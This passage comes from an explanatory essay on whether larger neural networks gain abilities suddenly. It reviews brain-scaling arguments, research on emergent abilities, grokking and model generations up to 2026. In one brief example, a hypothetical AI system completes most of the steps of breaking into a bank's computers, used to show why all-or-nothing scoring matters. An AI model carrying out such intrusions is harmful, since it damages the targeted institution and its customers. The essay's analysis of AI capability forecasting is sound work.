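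One reply is that people take in far more than words. Cannell estimates that a human brain receives about 10^16 bits of data through its senses, a thousand times as much as Chinchilla got from its text. But children born blind miss most of those bits and still learn to talk, so the quantity can't be what matters. Evolution didn't supply the missing words either. The human genome can hold about 750 megabytes, most of it unrelated to the brain, while GPT-3's parameters take up hundreds of gigabytes. The genome has room for instincts and a good way of learning, but not for a large store of text.

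Shulman thinks brains do remarkably well given how little data they learn from. By DeepMind's rule, a network with 100 trillion parameters should learn from 2 quadrillion tokens, which would take a person more than ten million years to read. Every animal is badly undertrained by this standard, yet brains learn more efficiently than networks do. Developers therefore have room to improve their algorithms, which is encouraging for AI in general. But his view also implies that brains learn by a better method, which is a problem for step 3 because some of what looks like the effect of brain size may come from that method.

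### Do networks have to resemble brains?

Neuroscientists often harshly criticize the comparison between artificial and real neurons. Tomaso Poggio, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, told Quanta Magazine that artificial neurons are "caricatures". Developers train networks with backpropagation, which works backwards from each error to find how much each weight contributed to it. This method didn't come directly from neuroscience.

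Others think artificial networks and brains are alike at a more general level. In Discover Magazine's *AI and the Human Brain*, the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly says that the units in network models do something like what neurons do, and that this is more than a metaphor. Ev Fedorenko's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that artificial networks and the human brain can process sentences in a similar way. Nobody designed the networks to do this, so the similarity probably arises because both have to deal with the same language. This helps support step 3, although two systems can represent a sentence similarly and still improve at different rates as they grow.

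The intelligence of crows and parrots suggests that the brain's fine structure isn't decisive. When AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* compared the behaviour of birds and primates, participants did not judge either group more intelligent. But birds and primates both inherited living neurons from a common ancestor, and those neurons learn in similar ways, so the two groups are far more like each other than either is like a computer program.

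Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Shulman, mentioned the usual comparison with flight, in which birds showed that flying was possible and engineers then built jet engines that don't flap. This is a good answer to anyone who says that AI must copy the brain. But it doesn't help anyone predict what a larger network will do by looking at larger brains, because an engineer can't predict how an airliner will perform by studying larger birds.

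### Byrnes on the missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, accepts much of the biological side of the worm argument but rejects step 3 for language models. He argued in 2025 that the human cortex runs a learning algorithm that language models lack, and that no amount of scaling will give it to them.

Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units that all run roughly the same learning algorithm. Like Yudkowsky, he argues that a single design must underlie farming, science and rockets, because evolution had no time to add a separate ability for each. The design must also be fairly simple, since it has to fit in the genome. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If one of them were complete, someone could run it on a computer and get a system that sees, talks and founds companies, but the existing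 simulations are only toy models. Byrnes concludes that a powerful algorithm exists that nobody has found yet.

Byrnes's test is whether AI can carry out a large project with no human help, such as writing a business plan and building a company with revenue of a billion dollars a year. Groups of humans do this without smarter beings to keep them on track. He also points to how people learn new jobs. Someone who has never controlled a particular kind of robot improves within hours, whereas Byrnes expects developers of language models to collect new data or build a simulated training environment for each such task.

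Different algorithms can benefit differently from scale. Byrnes cites a 2020 comparison in which transformers and an older kind of network improved along different curves as they grew. So even if tripling the brain's size had alone transformed our ancestors, tripling the size of a network that learns in another way might do very little.

But if nobody knows what algorithm the cortex runs, nobody can be sure that language models lack an equivalent. The cortex and language models both build a general model of the world largely by predicting what comes next, and some people who have studied both expect the important differences to lie outside the cortex, in the parts of the brain that handle drives and rewards. The size of the genome doesn't settle the matter either, because the program that trains a language model is far smaller than the genome's 750 megabytes. Language models can also already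 learn some tasks from examples in their input, without any new training.

Byrnes also argued that language models get their power from imitating humans, which would keep them close to what humans already know. Training by reward weakens this argument, because a model can find a solution that no human has written down, as long as something can check it. Models can also work alone for much longer now than they could when he wrote. That counts somewhat against his prediction, though the projects he had in mind take people years.

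Byrnes thinks researchers will probably find the brain's algorithm sooner or later, that it will need surprisingly little computing power, and that the change will be sudden. If he is right, the worm argument would apply to a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and experience with language models would give little warning of it, so his view doesn't imply that AI is safe.

### What a brain can prove

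A human brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts, so matter can be arranged to think at a human level without a huge amount of power or space. This is true whether or not artificial neurons are good copies of real ones. The brain's existence is strong evidence against the claim that human-level AI is physically impossible, but it doesn't show that any particular kind of network will reach that level.

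Anyone who uses the brain to estimate how large a human-level AI must be, or when it will arrive, has to assume how efficiently the machine learns, and the estimates vary enormously with that assumption. Byrnes guesses that an AI using the brain's algorithm could reach human level with roughly 10^21 operations of training, a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. Cannell's figure is 10^25. Davidson started from a framework that also uses the brain as a guide, and his median estimate was 10^36 with 2020 algorithms. The highest figure is a million billion times the lowest, a larger ratio than the one between a human's lifetime computation and a worm's in Cannell's table.

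The dates differ accordingly. Cannell expected AI to match humans between 2026 and 2032. Davidson's model gave a median of 2043, and the older framework he had built on gave 2053. In 1988, Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, used the brain's estimated computing power and the falling price of hardware to predict human-level AI by about 2028. His date seems much less far-fetched now than it did then, but people have predicted so many dates from the same starting point that at least one was likely to look good.

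The human brain doesn't show that AI beyond the human level is possible, because the series of animals ends with humans and there is no next brain to examine. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if human ability were the highest that any system could reach, since Shulman's reasons why brains stopped growing concern food, disease and early death, none of which applies to a computer.

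## Do larger language models gain abilities suddenly?

Developers can train the same design of language model at several sizes and give every version the same questions. The scores are direct evidence about the last two steps of the worm argument, which concern whether larger networks gain abilities that smaller ones lack and whether they gain them suddenly.

### A forecast and a list of examples

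In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, published on 11 January 2022, Jacob Steinhardt expected AI systems to acquire many abilities that nobody had designed or intended, simply because developers had made them larger. He summarized the forecast this way a week later in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022).

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, adapted his idea into a definition that researchers could check against test results. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They gathered published scores from several families of models and plotted them against training compute, with each step on the axis representing a tenfold increase. In dozens of cases, the score stayed near the level of random guessing and then rose well above it.

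One test consisted of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Google's LaMDA models started to succeed only at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to mathematics, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute scored well above that.

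The third example shows that a model's failure doesn't always come from its design. In the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 failed when given only one worked example. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be GPT-3's design, which reads text in only one direction, and recommended trying a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM also read in one direction, and it failed at 62 billion parameters but succeeded at 540 billion.

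These graphs have few points. GPT-3's two largest versions have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual improvement anywhere in that thirteenfold gap would look sudden. The size needed to succeed at a task also varies between models. DeepMind's Chinchilla did well on MMLU with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as its predecessor, Gopher.

### How scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

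Wei and colleagues noticed that strict scoring might exaggerate some of the jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that strict scoring probably caused all of them.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Suppose its loss, the average prediction error that scaling laws describe, falls steadily as the model grows. The chance that a given token is correct is e^(−loss), so it rises steadily too. But under exact-match scoring, an answer gets credit only if every token is correct, so the chance that a five-token answer gets credit is e^(−5 × loss). In the invented example below, the loss halves whenever the number of parameters rises tenfold.

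| Parameters | Loss per token | Wrong tokens out of five, on average | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2 | 4.3 | 0.005% |
| 100 million | 1 | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 0.25 | 1.1 | 29% |
| 100 billion | 0.125 | 0.6 | 54% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, but most of the rise in perfect answers comes after the billion-parameter model. A short test makes the rise look even more sudden. On 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would score zero about half the time, so both could seem to lack the ability. The calculation treats errors as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors aren't, but the calculated curves closely resemble the published ones.

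The researchers tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could use at the time, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match scoring produced the familiar jump when the answers were four or five digits long. The researchers then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct them, and the jump became a steady improvement. They also wrote many more questions and found that even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right, more often than by chance.

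The experiment included only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so it can't rule out a sharp rise between those two sizes. But it does show that the original graphs could prove little about whether abilities appear suddenly.

Next they surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors, which uses 39 measures of success. If an ability really appears suddenly, it should do so under any reasonable measure. In a list of examples that Wei had compiled by hand, jumps appeared under only four of the 39, and two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of them. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. The 92% is less impressive if most BIG-Bench tests use one of these two measures anyway, so a further check, using the Brier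 score, was more informative. This score squares the difference between the probability a model gives each option and the truth. When they used it to rescore tests on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

They also pointed out that people who look at enough graphs will find some jumps by chance. With at least 220 tests, about 40 measures and about 10 families of models, there are nearly 90,000 combinations.

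Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One set of small networks compressed and then reconstructed photographs, and larger networks made steadily smaller errors. When the researchers instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, a new "ability" appeared suddenly. Other networks got steadily better at recognizing handwritten characters, but seemed to improve suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for recognizing several in a row.

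Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the examples of emergent abilities published so far were probably illusions, but they didn't claim that language models can't have such abilities. Stanford HAI, their university's AI institute, went much further in an article about the research, under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Experiments on arithmetic and handwriting can't support a forecast that broad.

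### When only a complete answer counts

Snell, Wallace and colleagues replied in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that in many practical cases the all-or-nothing measure is the one people care about. A program with one wrong character may not run. An AI system that completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to break into a bank's computers hasn't got in, and the bank may not know that it came close. Learning that the number of correct steps rose smoothly is little help to someone worried about the break-in.

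So even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every example, the consequences of an ability could still change suddenly while the ability itself improves smoothly. A smooth measure can give a warning while the strict score is still at zero, but only if somebody finds the right measure beforehand. That is easy for a sum, where one can count the wrong digits, but much harder for a failed proof or a business plan that loses money.

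### Thresholds in prediction error

Sudden gains on multiple-choice tests are harder to explain with the mirage theory, because each answer is a single letter and the model doesn't have to get a chain of tokens right. Wei and colleagues had already used this point to argue that strict scoring was at best part of the explanation.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the finished models, and copies saved during training, on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and mathematical word problems in each language), scores stayed at the level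 of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%.

Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, so a small model trained enough to reach a larger model's loss performed about as well. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. The link between loss and scores helps explain how Chinchilla could match Gopher with far fewer parameters.

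The threshold on the two exams also appeared when Du and colleagues measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option. This probability can rise by any small amount, but it stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues explain that this doesn't show any knowledge of the answers. With four options, a model that confidently picks one at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, where lower is better. A model can therefore halve its score just by learning to give every option the same probability. A similar effect may have smoothed LaMDA's results, in which case the rescoring hid a real threshold.

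Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually after the threshold, without a sudden jump, like the size of the largest cluster in a random network. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their way of dividing it into tokens, and they caution that larger models may not have further thresholds.

The bend in MMLU scores may also come partly from models learning the exam's format, which is hardly a new kind of thought. A model has to learn to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter before its score can reflect what it knows.

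### The luck of the training run

Most graphs of scores against size show one model at each size. But training involves chance, because the parameters start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the seed determines both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

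In one experiment, researchers trained 200 transformers at each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others mostly couldn't, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models and the average score rose fairly gradually. But the most common score jumped from low to high at the size where successes began to outnumber failures.

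This matters because developers can rarely afford to train a large model more than once. If 20% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a developer who trains one model of each size has a 48% chance of seeing a failure and then a success, which looks like a sudden jump. The developer also has an 8% chance of seeing the ability vanish. Zhao and colleagues found that they could get either a sudden jump or a steady improvement from the same experiment by choosing the random seed.

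Their results count partly against the mirage theory. They rescored the addition models by the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes smoothly, and the models still fell into two groups. Each model either had or hadn't learned a method that works for longer numbers. But the results also count against the idea that an ability appears at a fixed model size, since some small models had it and some larger ones didn't.

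One change really was abrupt. No single-layer model learned to add the longer numbers, however wide the researchers made it, although these models added shorter numbers perfectly. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, which Zhao and colleagues think is the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs didn't succeed until the models were even larger, so someone who trained only one model of each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

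They found the same kind of split in Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. Because training these from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, they randomized the last part of a finished model and trained it again on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the model with 500 million parameters never learned to answer in the right format and scored close to zero, while others scored 25% or more. All copies of the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher. But they went through the data five times with the larger model and only twice with the smaller one, so size may not be the only reason the larger model did better.

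In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. English speakers turn "The dog that can bark will sleep" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

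As language models grow, their scores on particular tests sometimes rise far faster than smaller models' results would suggest. Strict scoring, short tests and wide gaps between the model sizes tested probably explain many of the published cases, though not all. Where researchers have trained enough models to see how scores change with size, they have mostly found a bend in the curve or a steady change in the odds of success.

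### Sudden changes inside a model

How a model works could also change suddenly even if its score improves smoothly. Researchers have found changes like this by tracking individual models during training.

Transformers look back at earlier text using parts called attention heads. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI developer, described a kind they called induction heads. An induction head finds the last place where the current token appeared and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned Agnes Okafor and "Agnes" appears again, the induction head makes "Okafor" more likely. Induction heads form during a short period early in training, when the model also becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Models with one layer don't form them, because the mechanism needs one head to pass information to another in a later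 layer.

This is a good example of a difference in amount becoming a difference in kind, because a network with two layers can follow a procedure that a network with one layer can't. Size mattered to von Neumann's self-copying machine for the same reason.

Another well-known case is grokking. In the original experiments, also from 2022, small networks learned clock arithmetic, in which the numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed limit. They soon memorized the sums in their training data but did no better than chance on others. After much more training on the same sums, they suddenly began to get the others right. Branwen had guessed at this kind of switch from memorizing to a general procedure.

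Neel Nanda and colleagues, including Steinhardt, analyzed how one of these networks worked in 2023. They found that it had built its general procedure gradually while its score on new sums stayed flat. The score jumped only late in training, as the network got rid of the answers it had memorized. The seemingly sudden improvement was largely the end of a slow change, but nobody could have measured that change without first working out how the network did its sums.

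Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a similar change in a 3.6-million-parameter model trained on the text of Shakespeare's plays, one character at a time. They tracked the length of its words, how many were real and how varied its vocabulary was. Early in training, all these measures changed together as the output went from fragments to words, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. They conclude that the model reorganized itself. But a word is correct only if all its letters are, so a count of correct words can jump for the same reason that exact-match scores do. Hong and Hong say that their measures avoid this problem. Unlike Olsson's and Nanda's teams, however, they didn't find a mechanism and inferred the reorganization from the model's output.

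In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for why language models' overall loss falls so smoothly if the models do change abruptly inside. A model may learn many separate skills, each fairly suddenly, starting with the most useful. If there were 10,000 equally valuable skills, learning one would close only 0.01% of the gap between the worst and best possible loss. That is too little to notice on a graph, so thousands of these small jumps could look like a smooth scaling law.

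We therefore have good evidence that small networks can reorganize abruptly during training and that some mechanisms require a minimum number of layers. It is much less certain that large models gain their valuable abilities in the same way. Grokking happens when a network trains repeatedly on a small set of examples, whereas developers usually show a language model most of its text only a few times. Du and colleagues suggest that a model might still master a narrow pattern such as addition in this way while learning everything else. But nobody has shown that one internal change gave a large model a broad new ability, such as planning or research, and the comparison between apes and humans suggests a change of that breadth.

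### Predicting a jump from smaller models

Once a model scores above chance on a test, developers can often predict how well larger models will do. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results on programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Predicting is much harder when every existing model still scores at chance, because the scores of larger models could stay flat or start to rise at any point.

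Snell and colleagues got some information out of these models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher loss than models that had only seen a few examples in their prompt. The more examples the researchers used in fine-tuning, the weaker the model that could succeed. They measured how the threshold moved as they reduced the number of examples. They then extended the trend down to the handful that would fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

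They tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of models with public copies saved during training. They made predictions from the version with 3 billion parameters, which performed at or near chance on all four tests, and checked them against the versions with 7 and 13 billion. Each predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. Then they left out the later copies of the small model to see how early the method would have worked.

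| Test | What the model must do | Training compute at the threshold, relative to the earliest successful prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Solve mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer questions that need common sense | 1.9 times |

This was real progress on an unsolved problem, but a fourfold increase in compute is small compared with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which was about 300-fold. The method would therefore have been little help in predicting GPT-3's new abilities. An error of 0.1 is also larger than it sounds. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to LLaMA 2, a family of models from Meta, the loss of the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, differed by 0.15 from that of a hypothetical version with 325 billion.

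That calculation was also their only attempt to predict something no model in the family had done. The LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test, and the method estimated the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 model of that size. Meta later trained a different model with 405 billion parameters, but it used different data, so it isn't a fair test.

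Fine-tuning also shows that a model with a low score can be close to having an ability. A few hundred examples were sometimes enough to take a model from guessing to modest success. Snell and colleagues don't know whether the extra training brings out something the model could already do or helps it learn something new. Either way, if a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability and doesn't find it, users who can fine-tune the model still might.

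Training many small models might give another early warning. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a few runs succeeded at sizes where most failed, so a rare success among small models could show that an ability is becoming possible. Predicting a change inside a model is harder. Nanda's team could track their network's hidden progress only because they had already worked out what it was learning, and nobody understands a large language model that well.

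So forecasters can predict some jumps in scores a short way ahead, but they can't yet predict internal changes in large models. Even forecasting scores requires a test for the ability, and developers may not have thought to test for the unintended abilities that originally concerned Steinhardt.

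## What did each new generation of models add?

Anyone can look back at what each public model turned out to do, even though forecasters may lack a test for an ability nobody has seen yet. Between 2019 and 2023 those models grew by a far larger factor than the size difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's, so they are a rough test of the worm argument's conclusion. The test is harder to interpret after 2023 because developers changed much more than size.

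### A thousandfold in four years

OpenAI reported that GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. It has never published the size of GPT-4 (2023), but *If Anyone Builds It* cites an unofficial estimate of about 1.8 trillion. If that estimate is right, GPT-4 was about ten times as large as GPT-3 and about 1,200 times as large as GPT-2.

Each generation could do something that the one before couldn't do reliably. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed these gains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarizes. GPT-2 was the first to write coherent paragraphs consistently. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could get better answers by writing out its reasoning first. Some of these gains were easy to miss.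 In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen remarked that no one would have expected what GPT-3 could write from its scores on standard language tests.

A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's. A 1,200-fold increase in parameters equals about five successive fourfold increases. The parameter count may exaggerate the last of these, because GPT-4 reportedly uses only some of its parameters for each token, but measuring by training compute gives a similar result. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2 and, by outside estimates, about 65 times as much again for GPT-4. Davidson equated the step from chimpanzee to human with a roughly tenfold increase in training compute, so OpenAI took about four such steps in four years.

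No new generation of models produced a jump like the one between chimpanzees and humans. GPT-4 was much more useful than GPT-3, but people still had to check its work and plan any long task for it. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which making a mind four times larger always transforms it.

Biology never supported that version either. A rhesus monkey has 6.4 billion neurons and a chimpanzee about 28 billion, more than four times as many, yet chimpanzees don't surpass monkeys the way humans surpass chimpanzees. Evolution therefore also produced a fourfold increase without a great jump in ability before the increase that led to humans. A defender of the worm argument needs only one increase to bring a new kind of capability, and can say that AI hasn't reached it yet.

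Someone with no other information could use Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible underlying rate as equally likely at the start. After five fourfold increases without a break, the rule gives a 1/7 chance, or about 14%, of a break at the next one. The rule treats all the increases as interchangeable, which they surely aren't, but it is a fair guide to how much the evidence should count. Five such increases should move an open-minded person some way towards scepticism, but not very far.

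### Alexander, Marcus and the five-year-old

In 2022, before GPT-4 came out, two writers argued over whether making language models bigger would be enough to fix their mistakes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had published lists of simple questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that OpenAI's next model usually got most of them right.

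Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but he attributed the improvement to larger collections of data about how people put words together. He thought the models still had no internal model of the world, so anyone who tried could break them. He offered to bet that if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data, and OpenAI gave him unrestricted access to it, he and a colleague would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

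Alexander turned the bet down because he expected to lose it, but he disputed the inference that models would always fail at what they couldn't yet do. He put the size of the brain at 100 trillion parameters, an estimate he called irresponsible. By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned somewhat better. These two results can't show that a brain-sized network would fail.

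Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. A five-year-old isn't missing a brain lobe that adults have, so a poor score doesn't prove that some special mechanism is absent. Alexander suspected that the ability to model the world comes from deeper pattern-matching as more brainpower becomes available. He thought the leap from apes to humans fitted this, because five million years was long enough for an ape's brain to grow but too short for a fundamentally new design to evolve. He put his confidence at close to 50%.

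GPT-4, released in March 2023, handled many of the old questions, but users soon found new ones that it got wrong, so Marcus would have won his bet. Alexander has done better on the larger question. Later models kept answering questions that earlier ones had failed, and by 2026 OpenAI was reporting that its models had answered open questions in mathematics, which is hard to explain if they have only a superficial knowledge of how words go together.

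But developers had also trained the models that did this to reason, let them think for longer and given them software tools, so nobody ever ran a clean test of size alone. Alexander had anticipated this difficulty in his forecasts. He gave a 66% chance that the first AI most people agree is general would descend from deep learning without a shift to the hand-built symbolic systems that Marcus favours. He gave only a 40% chance that it would need no further shift in method, apart from additions such as sensors and larger attention windows. Training models to reason could well count as such a shift. Marcus can also say that a model is borrowing from symbolic software when it writes and runs a program to check its sums. The two sides could now agree about everything the models can do and still disagree about whether size explains it.

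### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that people picture intelligence as a line with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argued that on a line long enough to include mice and chimpanzees, the two men would be at almost the same point, since their brains are nearly identical. An AI that moved along this line at a steady pace would spend a long time below the village idiot, then pass Einstein soon after passing him.

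Researchers took 62 years to get from the first perceptron to GPT-3, which did slightly worse than a five-year-old on Marcus's questions. Six years after GPT-3, models were answering open questions in mathematics. If these are fair markers, AI crossed most of the human range in about a tenth of the time it took to reach the bottom of it, and Yudkowsky was right that the range is narrow compared with the whole scale of intelligence.

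Six years is still a long time for anyone who expected weeks. In that time, hundreds of millions of people used AI systems that were worse than an expert, and companies built businesses on them. Yudkowsky had already conceded in 2021, after watching Go programs, that the interval was wider than he used to think.

Placing all minds on a single line is a bigger problem for his picture than the speed of progress. GPT-4 could recall more facts than Einstein but made mistakes that a child wouldn't. AI was never at the village idiot's level, because in any given year it was better than him at some things and worse at others. Answering a question that mathematicians have already posed also doesn't show that a system could do what Einstein did, which was to see that physicists were asking the wrong questions.

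### Steady averages and sudden scores

Two organizations have each tried to measure the general ability of AI models on a single scale. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, much as a chess rating combines results from many games. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures how long a task AI models can complete.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a logistic curve for each model, which gives the model's chance of success at a task of any length. The curve has the same shape as the invented success curve for worms and humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half.

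| Model | Released | Parameters | 50% time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 1.8 trillion (unofficial) | about 4 minutes | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | unpublished | about 3.6 hours | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | unpublished | – | 167 |

Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since September 2024. Astra's score was therefore roughly on trend, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026).

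METR's figures are less precise than they look. METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January with a larger set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2024 went from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate used. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was 14.5 hours at 50% but only about an hour at 80%. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The best models reached that limit in spring 2026, so the horizons can't show whether progress has since sped up.

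Scores on some individual tests, by contrast, have risen sharply. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, though on a corrected set of problems.

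Models' average performance can rise steadily while their score on one test jumps, because test scores follow an S-shaped curve. Large improvements barely move the score while a model is much too weak for the test, but the same improvements raise it a lot once the model's ability is close to the test's difficulty. Using the odds of success (successes per failure) removes this distortion. On ARC-AGI-3, the odds rose from 0.005 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September. That is a threefold rise per month in the first period and slightly less in the second. Three scores from three models are too few to prove a trend, but they look like fast and fairly even progress, with no sign of a leap in the summer.

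Test designers make such curves more common because they want tests that current models fail. Scores on a new test therefore nearly always start close to zero and can only go up. At any moment some tests are at the bottom of their curves, a few are in the steep middle and others have levelled off at the top, so an index that combines them rises smoothly. Michaud and colleagues explained smooth loss curves in much the same way, as the sum of many small jumps.

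Jumps in individual abilities still matter, even though the index is smooth. Someone who cares about one ability, such as breaking into computers, will be affected when that ability improves rapidly, regardless of the average.

Even average scores have not risen at a steady rate. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. The whole change came from OpenAI, which introduced models trained to reason around then. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. METR estimates the increase at about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses another reading, in which Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single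 jump at a model called Claude Mythos, with the same rate of improvement before and after. Unreleased models fit a lasting change of pace better.

Progress also looks more sudden when companies release models less often. GPT-3 came out a year after GPT-2 and was a hundred times larger. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 44 major models in 2026 up to 18 November, about one a week, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases in ten days that month, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, Anthropic reports 69.9% for Fable 5.2 and 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, which it had released seven weeks earlier. People can easily get used to steps this small. But Anthropic also has an unreleased model from November that scores well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*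 (2026), so the public sees the most capable models late.

### What changed besides size

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Since 2024 they have put far more effort into a second stage, reinforcement learning. They give the model problems with checkable answers, let it write out its reasoning, and adjust its parameters to make reasoning that led to a correct answer more likely. The resulting models also do better when they think for longer. Software around the model, called a harness, lets it run programs, search for information and keep notes. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka says roughly that pretraining gives a model knowledge, reinforcement learning gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge.

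Changing only the harness can greatly change a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and on the same day the same network scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own method of managing what the model keeps in its context.

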